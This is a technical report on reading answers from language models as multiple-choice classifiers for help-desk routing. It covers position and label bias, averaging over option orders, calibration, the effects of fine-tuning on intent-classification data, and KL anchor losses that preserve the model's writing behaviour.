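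The shift from option 10 to option 1 after training could be ordinary position bias rather than an effect of the shared digit, because option 1 is first in the list and option 10 is last. Li and Wagle suggest repeating the training with a tokenizer that groups digits, such as Phi-4's, so that the two options no longer share a first token. If the shift disappeared, the shared digit would be the likely cause, and if it remained, position would be a better explanation.

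Changing the tokenizer also means changing the model, which complicates the comparison. A simpler check would keep Qwen and label the last option 20 instead of 10. If the shared digit matters, the lost answers should then go to option 2.

### When a name and its description disagree

A help desk might write an option as "Billing: invoices, payments and refunds". The name and the description usually agree, but a company's own rule may appear only in the description. Azizi and colleagues tested which of the two determines the answer. They used two open decision models, Laya and VON, on 833 questions about the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another:

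| What each option contains | Laya | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Name and matching description | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Name only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Letter and description | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Another option's name, correct description | 13.6% | 85.1% |

The last row counts an answer as right if it follows the description. Laya can use the descriptions, as the third row shows, but its answers mostly don't depend on them when the names are meaningful. Ordinary language models had the same weakness when a readout scored the names as text. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 83.3% to 52.9% when the names were wrong.

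The names don't affect VON's answers because its program never passes them to the model. Azizi and colleagues confirmed this by changing one expression in each program without changing the weights. When Laya's program no longer passed the names to the model, Laya scored 80.7% whatever the names were. When VON's program did pass them, VON's score fell to 22.8% if the names were wrong.

Neutral labels avoid much of the problem. In a second test, the rule for escalating a support ticket appeared only in the description:

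| Labels | Laya | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "escalate" and "hold" | 74.2% | 78.9% |
| A and B | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| "alpha" and "beta" | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 87.4% | not tested |

Digits worked nearly as well as letters for Laya, but numbering helps only if the number replaces the name. In "[1] Escalate: the customer is on the Enterprise plan", the model still reads "Escalate" and could answer by that word's ordinary meaning instead of the rule. When the company's rule differs from the ordinary meaning of the name, writing only the rule after the number is safer. When the name is a good guide, leaving it out can lower accuracy, as it did for Laya on the first set of questions.

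A confidence threshold does not protect against errors caused by wrong names. With matching names, a randomly chosen right answer from Laya had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. With wrong names, this fell to 24%, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. In the escalation test, telling Laya to ignore the names added only 1.4 points, while switching to letters added 15.1. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking a question twice with different names and the same descriptions. If the probabilities differ, the names affect the decision.

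### Averaging over several orders

A program can reduce position bias without training by asking the same question in several orders and combining the answers. Suppose the message makes billing twice as likely as account access, but the model triples the odds of whichever option comes first. The odds of billing over account access are then 6 to 1 when billing is listed first and 2 to 3 when account access is listed first.

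| | Billing | Account access |
|---|---|---|
| Billing listed first | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Account access listed first | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The preferred team changes with the order, but the average gives the correct odds of 2 to 1. Averaging the probabilities directly would give billing a probability of 0.63, which is close but not exact.

For K options, the method in the *AnyJev Technical Report* uses K rotations of the list, each starting one option later, so that every option occupies every position once. If $q_t(i)$ is the probability of option i in rotation t, the result is

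$$a_i = \frac{\log q_1(i) + \log q_2(i) + \dots + \log q_K(i)}{K}, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's logit, these amounts add up to the same total for every option when each option appears equally often in every position, so the bias cancels. A fixed preference for a label cancels too, because the labels stay in place while the options move.

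The report gives these averages over eleven unmodified models for the first two tasks and eight for the third:

| | 20 banking intents | 20 newsgroup topics | Two-option security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by reversing the list | 32.8% | 33.4% | 18.0% |
| The same, after averaging | 13.8% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy with one order | 66.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy after averaging | 73.7% | 66.8% | 73.3% |

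All eleven models improved on both long lists, but one weak model, SmolLM2-1.7B, accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the average gain falls from 7.2 to 5.4 points on one list and from 5.9 to 3.0 on the other. On the public JevBench items, which have few options, averaging added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

With two options, the two rotations are the only possible orders, so the result can't depend on the order in which they are first listed. Three options have six orders. Starting from A, B, C gives the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, while starting from C, B, A gives the other three. Either way, each option appears in every position, but its neighbours differ, and the model processes the options in relation to each other.

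Averaging also costs more. With four teams, each decision takes four prompts, which would raise Li and Wagle's estimate of $30 per million decisions to at most about $120. The increase can be smaller because the message comes before the options, so a program can reuse the computation for it.

For longer lists, AnyJev stops reading rotations once one option has a large enough lead. On an 18-option task, it read 7.3 rotations on average, chose the same option as averaging all rotations in 98.7% of decisions, and handled 2.2 times as many decisions per second. Choosing the stopping threshold more carefully, and checking it on separate data, raised the average to 10.6 rotations.

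Agreement across orders is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the 1,700-question study, a vote over eight orders raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point, and more than a third of the answers it gave in all eight orders were wrong.

### Correcting for a favoured label

Another remedy estimates how much the model favours each label in general and divides that out. AnyJev takes the average probability of each label over many inputs, which don't need known answers. Suppose "yes" averages 0.60 and "no" 0.40, and the model gives a new message 0.70 and 0.30. Dividing gives 1.17 and 0.75, which rescale to 0.61 and 0.39. (AnyJev applies a slightly weaker correction.)

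This correction works only if the average reflects bias. If 90% of a company's mail concerns billing and billing is always option A, a high average for A is mostly correct, and dividing it out makes the answers worse. On the two 20-option tasks, the correction raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.7 points beyond the gain from averaging. But on a much larger set of 46,320 decisions, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0%.

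Azizi and colleagues estimated the bias by sending the question with an empty message. In the escalation test with meaningful names, correcting for this estimate raised Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 86.3% but reduced VON from 85.2% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. VON's preferences on an empty message come from the descriptions, so the correction removed information needed for the answer. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) sets the same condition for questions about images, where the average should be divided out only when it estimates bias and not the answer.

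### Removing the dependence on order

Sorting the options alphabetically makes the answer independent of the caller's order and takes very little computation. Every caller then gets the same prompt, but "Account access" always comes first and keeps any advantage that position brings. Sorting the options and then averaging over their rotations addresses both the caller's order and the position advantage, but requires all K prompts.

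Huang and colleagues propose Runoff, a method that needs less computation than averaging over all rotations. The model first scores each option alone, so order cannot affect the scores. The program keeps the top options, at least three and enough to hold 99% of the probability, and then averages over rotations of only those. With twenty options and three finalists, the model processes 20 + 3² = 29 options, compared with 20² = 400 for all the rotations.

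They compared the methods on five sets of questions:

| | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Answers changed by a shuffle | Gemma 4 12B: accuracy | Answers changed by a shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 63.5% | 22.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| All rotations | 66.8% | 11.6% | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| Runoff | 65.8% | 0% | 72.2% | 0% |

With twenty options, Runoff was three to four times as fast as using all rotations. It scored lower on MMLU-Pro, by 1.5 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Gemma, because the first round more often eliminated the right answer on questions that need reasoning. With four or five options, about as many as the help desk has, Runoff took roughly as long as all rotations and was 1.0 to 1.5 points less accurate. Shuffling the options still changed 3.0% of Qwen's answers and 5.8% of Gemma's when all rotations were used, so a company with a short list has to choose between Runoff's more consistent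 answers and the slightly higher accuracy of all rotations.

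## Fine-tuning on intent classification: where it helps and where it harms

Intent classification means working out from a message what its writer wants. The help desk's sorting problem is one example. Large public datasets contain messages labelled with the correct intent, and Li and Wagle fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on some of them. Both models became much better at sorting bank queries, but the larger one became worse at other decisions until the researchers changed the mix of training examples.

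### The training sets

The intent set, which came first, has 95,461 examples from five public datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Requests to a general assistant | 151 | 15,207 |
| MASSIVE | Requests to a voice assistant | 60 | 11,390 |
| Bitext | Customer support for online shops | 27 | 21,839 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 5 | 9,139 |
| HellaSwag | How a described situation continues | 4 | 37,886 |

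The top three datasets are intent classification, and they supply 51% of the examples.

Li and Wagle then built four mixed sets. These keep 1,000 examples from each of the three intent datasets and replace CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag with questions that need more reasoning:

| Mixed set | Intent examples | Short reasoning examples | Long-document examples | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 282 |
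| 21,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 | 0 | 657 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 | 0 | 938 |
| 12,000, with long documents | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 375 |

Each training step updates the weights using a batch of 32 examples. A full pass over the intent set takes 2,984 steps, and the 4B model also had a short run of 100 steps on 3,000 examples from that set. Every run described here trains all of the model's weights and includes the anchor penalty. Li and Wagle trained each version once, with one random seed, and they warn that differences of one or two points between versions are probably due to chance.

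No examples from Banking77 or JevBench went into training. A filter also removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words, or an identical sentence of at least six words, with a test question. It removed an argument in LogiQA 2.0, one of the reasoning datasets, that also appears in MMLU. Banking77 still resembles the training data, though. Some intent names in the training data also occur in the test sets, and CLINC150 has bank-related intents such as "account_blocked".

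### Sorting bank queries

All the training sets raised accuracy on Banking77, with its 77 intents:

| Training set | 4B model | 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 22.2% |
| Intent set, 3,000 examples | 74.6% | not run |
| Intent set, all examples | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| Mixed, 9,000 | 75.9% | 60.4% |
| Mixed, 21,000 | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Mixed, 30,000 | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Mixed, 12,000 with long documents | 75.2% | 60.5% |

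The test has 3,080 questions, so chance cannot explain gains of this size. With the full intent set, the 4B model got about 237 more questions right than before.

Training the 4B model on 3,000 examples, about 3% of the intent set, produced 5.6 points of its 7.7-point gain. The mixed sets, with 3,000 intent examples each, did about as well. A company that wants this kind of improvement therefore doesn't need tens of thousands of examples.

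For comparison, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to nine billion parameters and no training for the task. The models averaged 38.8% on 500 Banking77 questions, and none exceeded 80%. The comparison is rough because those models had to write out the name of the intent and many are older than Qwen3.5-4B, but it suggests that 69.0% was a good result for an unmodified model of this size.

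Training on Banking77's own examples works much better than training on similar tasks. In *DeepOpen*, Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026) trained a classifier with about 396 million parameters, fewer than Qwen3-0.6B, on all 10,003 official training examples. Its best run got 94.1% of the test questions right. Far fewer examples can be enough. *RuleChef* (2026) cites earlier models that reached 86–87% with ten examples per intent.

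| System | Banking77 examples used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | 0 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on similar tasks | 0 | 74.0–76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing its answer | 0 | 86.0% |
| Earlier models cited in *RuleChef* | 770 | 86–87% |
| Classifier by Song and colleagues | 10,003 | 94.1% |

A likely reason for the gap is that each dataset separates similar intents differently. Banking77 has separate intents for a refund that isn't showing up and for a reverted card payment, and a customer asking where their money went could mean either. Only Banking77's examples show which answer its creators would choose. Ganesh and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in MASSIVE, where the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was confusing requests to play music with questions about music.

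A help desk with a few hundred labelled messages and a stable list of teams should probably train a model on them. But a classifier like the one in *DeepOpen* needs retraining for every new team, while Qwen3.5-4B can use a new list immediately, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

### The effect on other decisions

On JevBench, none of these versions of the 4B model beat the original:

| Training set | Right, of 231 | Won / lost | p | Long items right, of 37 | "Yes" answers, of 74 | ECE |
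|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 (81.4%) | – | – | 21 | 36 | 0.057 |
| Intent set, 3,000 examples | 179 (77.5%) | 12 / 21 | 0.16 | 22 | 55 | 0.092 |
| Intent set, all examples | 173 (74.9%) | 8 / 23 | 0.01 | 17 | 49 | 0.134 |
| Mixed, 9,000 | 188 (81.4%) | 14 / 14 | 1.0 | 23 | 44 | 0.067 |
| Mixed, 21,000 | 182 (78.8%) | 11 / 17 | 0.34 | 19 | 43 | 0.094 |
| Mixed, 30,000 | 178 (77.1%) | 10 / 20 | 0.10 | 17 | 43 | 0.094 |
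| Mixed, 12,000 with long documents | 185 (80.1%) | 13 / 16 | 0.71 | 22 | 45 | 0.070 |

"Won" counts questions that only the fine-tuned model got right, and "lost" counts those that only the original got right. The p-value, from a sign test, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither model were better.

Only the model fine-tuned on the full intent set showed a decline that is unlikely to be due to chance. Results on the six general benchmarks, with 4,000 questions, support this, as that model's average fell by 1.2 points, mostly because it lost about four points each on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

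Fine-tuning on the mixed sets barely changed the results of knowledge tests. Accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.8 points on MMLU and by −1.6 to +0.9 on MMLU-Pro. TriviaQA, where the model must recall facts without a text to consult, changed by −0.6 to +1.0. This is unsurprising, because practice at choosing from lists doesn't teach the facts these tests require. The most consistent gain outside Banking77 was 1.6 to 4.0 points on WinoGrande. Its questions offer two options and test common sense, as do two of the reasoning datasets in the mixed sets.

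Fine-tuning might still improve a 4B model on JevBench despite these results. LoRA training on the 12,000-example set reached 84.0%, and Geuter and colleagues improved the same model on their own test by training it on 261,561 decisions.

A team that tested only on held-out examples of its training tasks would have missed the harm. As training on the intent set continued, the loss on Bitext fell from 0.65 to 0.001, even though accuracy on JevBench was getting worse. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right option, so that probability typically rose from about 52% to 99.9%. A separate check, in which the model wrote its answers, stopped improving after about 500 of the 2,984 steps.

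### What the intent set lacked

The intent set differs from JevBench in the kinds of questions it contains:

| Share of questions | Intent set | Mixed set, 9,000 | Public JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| Two options | 0% | 22% | 32% |
| Checking whether something is true | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| Right answer is "none" or "unknown" | 0.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Li and Wagle examined the errors of the model trained on the full intent set and found four patterns, each with a plausible cause in the data.

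After fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" too often. "Yes" is correct for 35 of JevBench's 74 yes/no items. The original model answered "yes" to 36 of the 74, and the fine-tuned model to 49. Fine-tuning raised the probability of "yes" on 58 of them. Across the whole benchmark, the fine-tuned model got 23 items wrong that the original had answered correctly. Of these, 11 were yes/no items, and the correct answer to ten of the 11 was "no".

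The intent set has no yes/no questions. In nearly all its examples, one of the options fits the text and the model has to find it. A model fine-tuned on these examples may wrongly answer yes when asked whether a statement fits the text. At the help desk, for example, it could confirm that "the customer reports a double charge" when the message only mentions a charge.

The length of training doesn't explain this bias. After only 100 steps, the 4B model answered "yes" 55 times, more often than after the full pass. The 0.6B model shifted in the same direction, from 34 "yes" answers to 48. Part of the shift could be a preference for the first option, if "yes" always comes first in the prompt, since training also moved some MMLU-Pro answers to option 1. A test with the two options swapped would separate a preference for "yes" from a preference for the first option.

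Fine-tuning also lowered the average probability of options such as "none of these" from 5.6% to 1.0%. "None of these" is the right answer in only 250 of the 95,461 training examples, so ignoring it adds very little to the training loss. At the help desk, a job application sent to the wrong address would then go to one of the four teams, even if the list had an option for messages that belong to none of them.

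On hard questions with several options, the model more often followed a misleading keyword. The message "I don't want a refund, I just want to log in", for example, contains the keyword for billing but should go to the account team. Most of the intent examples can be solved by spotting a word. *RuleChef* makes the same point about Banking77, where a keyword is enough to detect an intent like "exchange_rate" but not one like "beneficiary_not_allowed".

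Finally, the model became overconfident. Its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134, and its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. The easy training examples probably contributed. When almost every answer is right, as in the extreme case of 99.9% on Bitext, the model can reduce its loss further only by becoming more certain. On harder questions, that certainty lets more wrong answers pass a threshold such as the help desk's 0.80.

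### Adding the missing kinds of question

To test these explanations, Li and Wagle added data of the kinds that were missing. The 9,000-example mixed set contains 1,000 examples from each of six reasoning datasets:

- ProofWriter asks whether a statement follows from given rules, with a balance of true, false and unknown answers.
- CosmosQA asks about short texts. The researchers selected its examples so that "none of the above" is right in 16% of them.
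- ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 ask about the logic of arguments, where keywords are little help.
- PIQA and αNLI offer two options and test common sense.

With this set, accuracy on JevBench returned to 81.4%. The fine-tuned model and the original each answered 14 questions correctly that the other got wrong, so they made the same number of mistakes overall. The fine-tuned model also kept a 6.9-point gain on Banking77.

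Training on the mixed set only partly removed the "yes" bias, though Li and Wagle describe it as eliminated. The model still answered "yes" 44 times, compared with 36 before training, and the other mixed sets gave 43 to 45. Calibration recovered more fully, to an ECE of 0.067, which is hard to distinguish from the original 0.057 on such a small benchmark.

The mixed set is also much smaller than the intent set, so the model trained for about a tenth as many steps. Shorter training alone is unlikely to explain the recovery, because an even shorter run, 100 steps on the intent set, produced the strongest "yes" bias. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

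The researchers caution that the repair might look better here than it would on new questions, because they chose the later training data after looking at errors on the public JevBench items and then measured the repair on the same items. They didn't use JevBench to set learning rates or select checkpoints. The same procedure should have helped the mixed sets beat the original model, but they didn't, so the lack of improvement on JevBench is a more trustworthy result than the repair.

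Similar vocabulary is a poor guide to which training data will help. The intent set shares more vocabulary with JevBench than the 9,000-example set does, yet training on it made the model worse on JevBench. Li and Wagle conclude that task format matters more. If a help desk also uses yes/no questions and a "none of these" option, the training data should include both, and "no" and "none of these" should be the right answer reasonably often.

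### Long documents

The 9,000-example set worked well, but two larger sets gave worse results on the 4B model. The 21,000-example set triples the number of reasoning questions, and the 30,000-example set adds three more datasets, on checking facts, reading comprehension and social common sense. The model trained on 21,000 examples got six JevBench questions wrong that the 9,000-example version got right, and corrected none of that version's errors (p = 0.03). The model trained on 30,000 examples got ten such questions wrong and also corrected none (p = 0.002).

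Many of the losses were on JevBench's 37 long items, which include policy documents and questions that combine several facts. The model answered 23 of these correctly when trained on 9,000 examples, 19 when trained on 21,000 and 17 when trained on 30,000. Long items are 16% of the benchmark but made up six of the ten questions that the 30,000-example version lost. No prompt in the intent set or these three mixed sets is longer than about 570 words, so extra training may have adapted the model to short texts and made it worse at long ones.

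The 12,000-example set adds long documents to the 9,000-example set, with 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Does a statement follow from this contract? | 2,100 tokens |
| MuSiQue | Do these 20 paragraphs contain enough to answer the question? | 2,400 tokens |
| QuALITY | Questions about a long article | 6,800 tokens |

Fine-tuned on this set, the 4B model got 22 of the long items right, about as many as the original model, which got 21. It correctly answered six long items that the version fine-tuned on 30,000 examples missed, and missed one that version got right (p = 0.13). Across all of JevBench, those counts were nine and two (p = 0.065).

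This is weaker evidence for long training documents than it first appears. Training on the 9,000-example set had not harmed performance on long items, and adding long documents to it changed the count from 23 to 22. The recovery appears only in comparison with training on the 30,000-example set, which included 21,000 more short reasoning examples and involved 2.5 times as many training steps. Li and Wagle acknowledge that the shorter training may have contributed. Adding the long documents to the 30,000-example set would better test whether they prevent the damage.

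The 0.6B model got seven of the 37 long items right before training. After training on the set with long documents, it got 14 right, including the original seven (p = 0.02). But it also got 13 right after training on the intent set, which has no long documents, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on training with long documents. Guessing gets 29.3% on JevBench's secret questions. If it works about as well on these items, it would get about 11 right, so the small model may have gone from slightly below guessing to slightly above it.

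Making the training examples about as long as the real inputs is still a sensible precaution. A company that attaches a ten-page refund policy to every message would take a risk by training only on single sentences.

### Why the small model gains more

On Banking77, the 0.6B model gained 37 to 42 points, while the 4B model, which had less to learn, gained 5 to 8. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's probabilities on long lists were worse than uniform ones. On held-out CLINC150 examples, its loss was 6.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.1% for the right intent, compared with 0.7% if all 151 options had the same probability. After training on the 9,000-example set, its loss was 0.91, or a typical probability of about 40%.

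Some of what it had to learn was probably how to answer with a label. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared two ways of answering with unmodified models. The model either gave the name of the category or gave a short label, such as a letter, that stood next to the name in the prompt. These are average accuracies over five datasets, including Banking77 and CLINC150:

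| Model | Category names | Short labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.4% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 79.5% |

With short labels, the model has to find the right category and then connect it to an arbitrary symbol. This extra step barely lowers the largest model's score but lowers most of the smaller models' scores considerably. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, did badly both ways, with 22.0% and 19.1%. Numbered options require the same step, and a few thousand examples could be enough to learn it, which would explain why the gains on Banking77 came so early. Qwen3.5-4B loses about seven points from this step, similar to its gain from fine-tuning. Cook and Song didn't test Qwen3-0.6B, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Scoring that model on the intent names before training would test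 it.

On JevBench, the small model's accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration improved a great deal:

| Training set, 0.6B model | JevBench accuracy | Won / lost | p | JevBench ECE | Average ECE, general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | – | – | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| Intent set, all examples | 53.7% | 22 / 29 | 0.40 | 0.204 | 0.158 |
| Mixed, 9,000 | 55.0% | 11 / 15 | 0.56 | 0.118 | 0.082 |
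| Mixed, 21,000 | 58.0% | 17 / 14 | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| Mixed, 30,000 | 58.9% | 17 / 12 | 0.46 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| Mixed, 12,000 with long documents | 58.0% | 17 / 14 | 0.72 | 0.118 | 0.100 |

None of the differences in accuracy is significant. Unlike the 4B model, the small model did not get worse with additional short examples. Its 30,000-example version correctly answered 14 questions that the 9,000-example version got wrong, while the reverse happened on five (p = 0.06). The small model's clearest gain in general knowledge and reasoning was on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to between 57.2% and 62.0%.

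The lower ECE comes mainly from lower confidence. Average confidence on JevBench fell from an estimated 85% to at most 68% after training on the 30,000-example set. The 68% limit is the accuracy after training (58.9%) plus the ECE, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

The same kind of training made the 4B model somewhat more overconfident, and the training loss probably explains the difference. Confident mistakes produce a very high loss. The loss is 4.6 when a model gives the right option a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.7 when it gives it 0.50. The small model made many confident mistakes on the training tasks, so it could reduce its loss by becoming less certain. The 4B model was right more often and could reduce its loss by becoming more certain.

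Temperature scaling can also reduce overconfidence, so better calibration alone is not a good reason to fine-tune the small model. Li and Wagle report only uncorrected probabilities, so their experiments don't show how much of the improvement could have been achieved by fitting a single temperature instead.

Even after fine-tuning, the small model is less accurate than the unmodified 4B model. Its best score on Banking77 is 64.0%, compared with 69.0% for the 4B model. On JevBench, its best score with these training sets is 58.9%, compared with 81.4%. Li and Wagle estimate that the small model costs about a seventh as much to run. Fine-tuning it makes sense when a team can't run a larger model, for example because the program has to work on a phone. Otherwise, the 4B model would give better decisions without any training.

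## Fine-tuning without damaging the model's other behaviour

A help desk may want the same model to sort messages and draft replies. Training the model to sort changes the weights it also uses to write replies, which can make those replies worse. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model only to classify, and checked at intervals whether it could still write an answer in a requested format. Its written answers began to disagree with its classifications as soon as training started. After the eleventh pass over the data it could hardly write at all, and by the thirteenth it produced strings of meaningless word fragments.

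Li and Wagle make at most one pass over their data, which is far gentler on the model. They also designed their training objective to change the model's preferences among the options and as little else as possible.

### A loss over the tree of digits

During training, the model reads the prompt, the prefix "Best answer: [" and the correct number. At each token of the number, the program takes the probabilities of the valid tokens only and rescales them to add up to one. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities of the correct tokens gives the probability of the correct option y, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

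$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n_y} \frac{p(c_{y,t} \mid x, c_{y,<t})}{m(c_{y,<t})}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} = -\log q(y \mid x)$$

Here m is the legal mass at each step. Suppose the correct option in the earlier twelve-option example is 12. The legal mass was 0.98 at both digits, and after "12" the closing bracket is the only valid token, so its rescaled probability is 1. This gives

$$q(12) = \frac{0.50}{0.98} \times \frac{0.60}{0.98} \times 1 \approx 0.312, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} = -\ln 0.312 \approx 1.16$$

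If training raised the two rescaled probabilities to 0.90 and 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.16.

The readout rescales only once, after it has scored every option. Rescaling at each step reduces the compute needed for training, because the loss then depends only on the predictions at each step of the correct number. For a list of 151 intents, one forward pass gives all the predictions needed, at most four, without scoring the other 150 completions.

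### What the loss leaves free

The tree loss depends only on the proportions among valid tokens. Suppose training made every valid first token a hundred times less likely, so that "1" fell to 0.005 and the legal mass to 0.0098. The ratio would still be 0.51 and the loss 1.16, although 99% of the probability would lie on tokens that don't begin an answer. The readout also rescales, so its decisions would stay the same. But if the model had to write its answer, it would probably write something other than a number.

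The loss also does not directly affect predictions outside the number, such as at the start of the reply, where the model would begin writing if the program did not supply the prefix, or after the closing bracket, where the model should stop. Those predictions can still change, because all predictions depend on the same weights.

### Three anchors

To limit these side effects, Li and Wagle add penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

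$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \parallel p_\theta) = \sum_i p_0(i) \log \frac{p_0(i)}{p_\theta(i)}$$

Here $p_0$ comes from the original model and $p_\theta$ from the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the new model gives little probability to something that the original thought likely. They use three such penalties, or anchors:

- **Legal mass.** This anchor compares the total probability of the valid tokens with what it was before training. A drop from 0.98 to 0.97 costs only 0.002, while the collapse to 0.0098 described above costs 4.4.
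- **Invalid tokens.** This one compares how the remaining probability is divided among all the other tokens. If "None" was the most likely of them before training, it should stay so.
- **Surrounding text.** The last one compares the whole next-token distribution at the start of the reply and after the closing bracket.

The program applies the first two anchors at every step of the correct number and at up to three randomly chosen points elsewhere in the tree. With four options, three points cover all the wrong branches. The full objective is

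$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}})$$

λ sets the weight of the anchors in the total loss. At λ = 0, only the tree loss remains. At λ = 1, Li and Wagle's default, a change that lowers the tree loss by 0.1 lowers the total loss only if it raises the sum of the anchors by less than 0.1.

Penalties of this kind are standard in reinforcement learning for language models. The usual form, given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, reduces the model's reward by λ times its KL divergence from a reference model. The lecture traces the idea to dialogue systems from 2017. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor that moves during training, partway between the current model and the frozen original.

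Some evidence suggests that staying close to the original model helps a fine-tuned model keep its abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot. The follow-up evidence is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation between greater divergence and more forgetting on one dataset, but often the opposite on another. Each comparison included only six training methods.

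The anchors need no second model in memory, because the program runs the original model once before training and stores its 64 most likely tokens at each anchored place, plus one figure for all the rest. This takes about half a kilobyte per distribution, compared with about a megabyte for the full vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B. Points off the correct path take more compute, since each needs its own run over the prompt. With three of them, training takes about 2.25 times as long as without anchors. That is practical at this scale, as the 9,000-example run on the 4B model took about 41 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

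### Benchmarks hardly show the damage

Li and Wagle trained both of their models on the 12,000-example set with long documents, using four values of λ. They did this once with full training and once with LoRA. These are the accuracies on the public JevBench items:

| λ | 4B, full | 4B, LoRA | 0.6B, full | 0.6B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 81.4% | 81.4% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 80.1% | 84.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
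| 0.1 | 79.7% | 82.7% | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.01 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 0 | 79.7% | 82.3% | 59.3% | 59.7% |

These figures don't show which models were trained without anchors. Even at λ = 0, the valid tokens kept at least 91% of the probability at the first answer position on every set of development questions, so the feared collapse of the legal mass didn't happen.

The damage appeared when the models had to write. Li and Wagle gave them the same prompt and prefix and let them continue for up to 32 tokens. A well-behaved model writes the number and the bracket, then stops. The table counts failures among the 231 items:

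| λ | 4B, full | 4B, LoRA | 0.6B, full | 0.6B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 4 |
| 0 | 69 | 9 | 176 | 108 |

For the 4B model, any text after the bracket counts as a failure. Of the 69 answers that continued, 44 ran to the 32-token limit, mostly with an explanation, and 25 added the option's text. This happened on 35 of the 37 long items.

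For the 0.6B model, a failure is an answer that reaches the length limit. The stricter count, which treats any text after the bracket as a failure, would be useless here because the unmodified model already wrote something after the bracket on 219 of the 231 items. After fine-tuning with λ = 1, it did so on 230. An anchor keeps the model close to its original behaviour, including its existing faults.

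These failures don't make the decisions worse. In the fully trained 4B model, the number at the start of every written answer matched the readout, so a program that ignores the rest gets the same accuracy. The program has to wait for the extra tokens unless it stops generation at the bracket.

General benchmarks also did not detect the change. Without anchors, the fully trained 0.6B model averaged 36.6% on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, factual recall and word prediction, one point more than before training. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 44.4% to 54.0%. These tests score probabilities, the final answer or compliance with stated instructions, so a reply that goes on too long can still get full marks.

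Some kinds of decision training do lower benchmark scores. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), fine-tuning on multiple-choice opinion questions lowered a model's scores on almost all of 15 knowledge topics. The paper suggests that training on answer letters interfered with how the model chose letters on other subjects. Li and Wagle's 4B model showed no such drop with this training set. It scored 77.1% on MMLU before training and 77.4% after full training without anchors, so anchors weren't needed to preserve its score.

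### Ordinary conversation

Li and Wagle tested whether a model that writes too much after "Best answer: [" also does so in ordinary chat. They collected 560 replies from each model, using 400 prompts from Dolly-15k, a collection of everyday requests, and 80 two-part conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench. They counted the replies that had not ended after 1,024 tokens.

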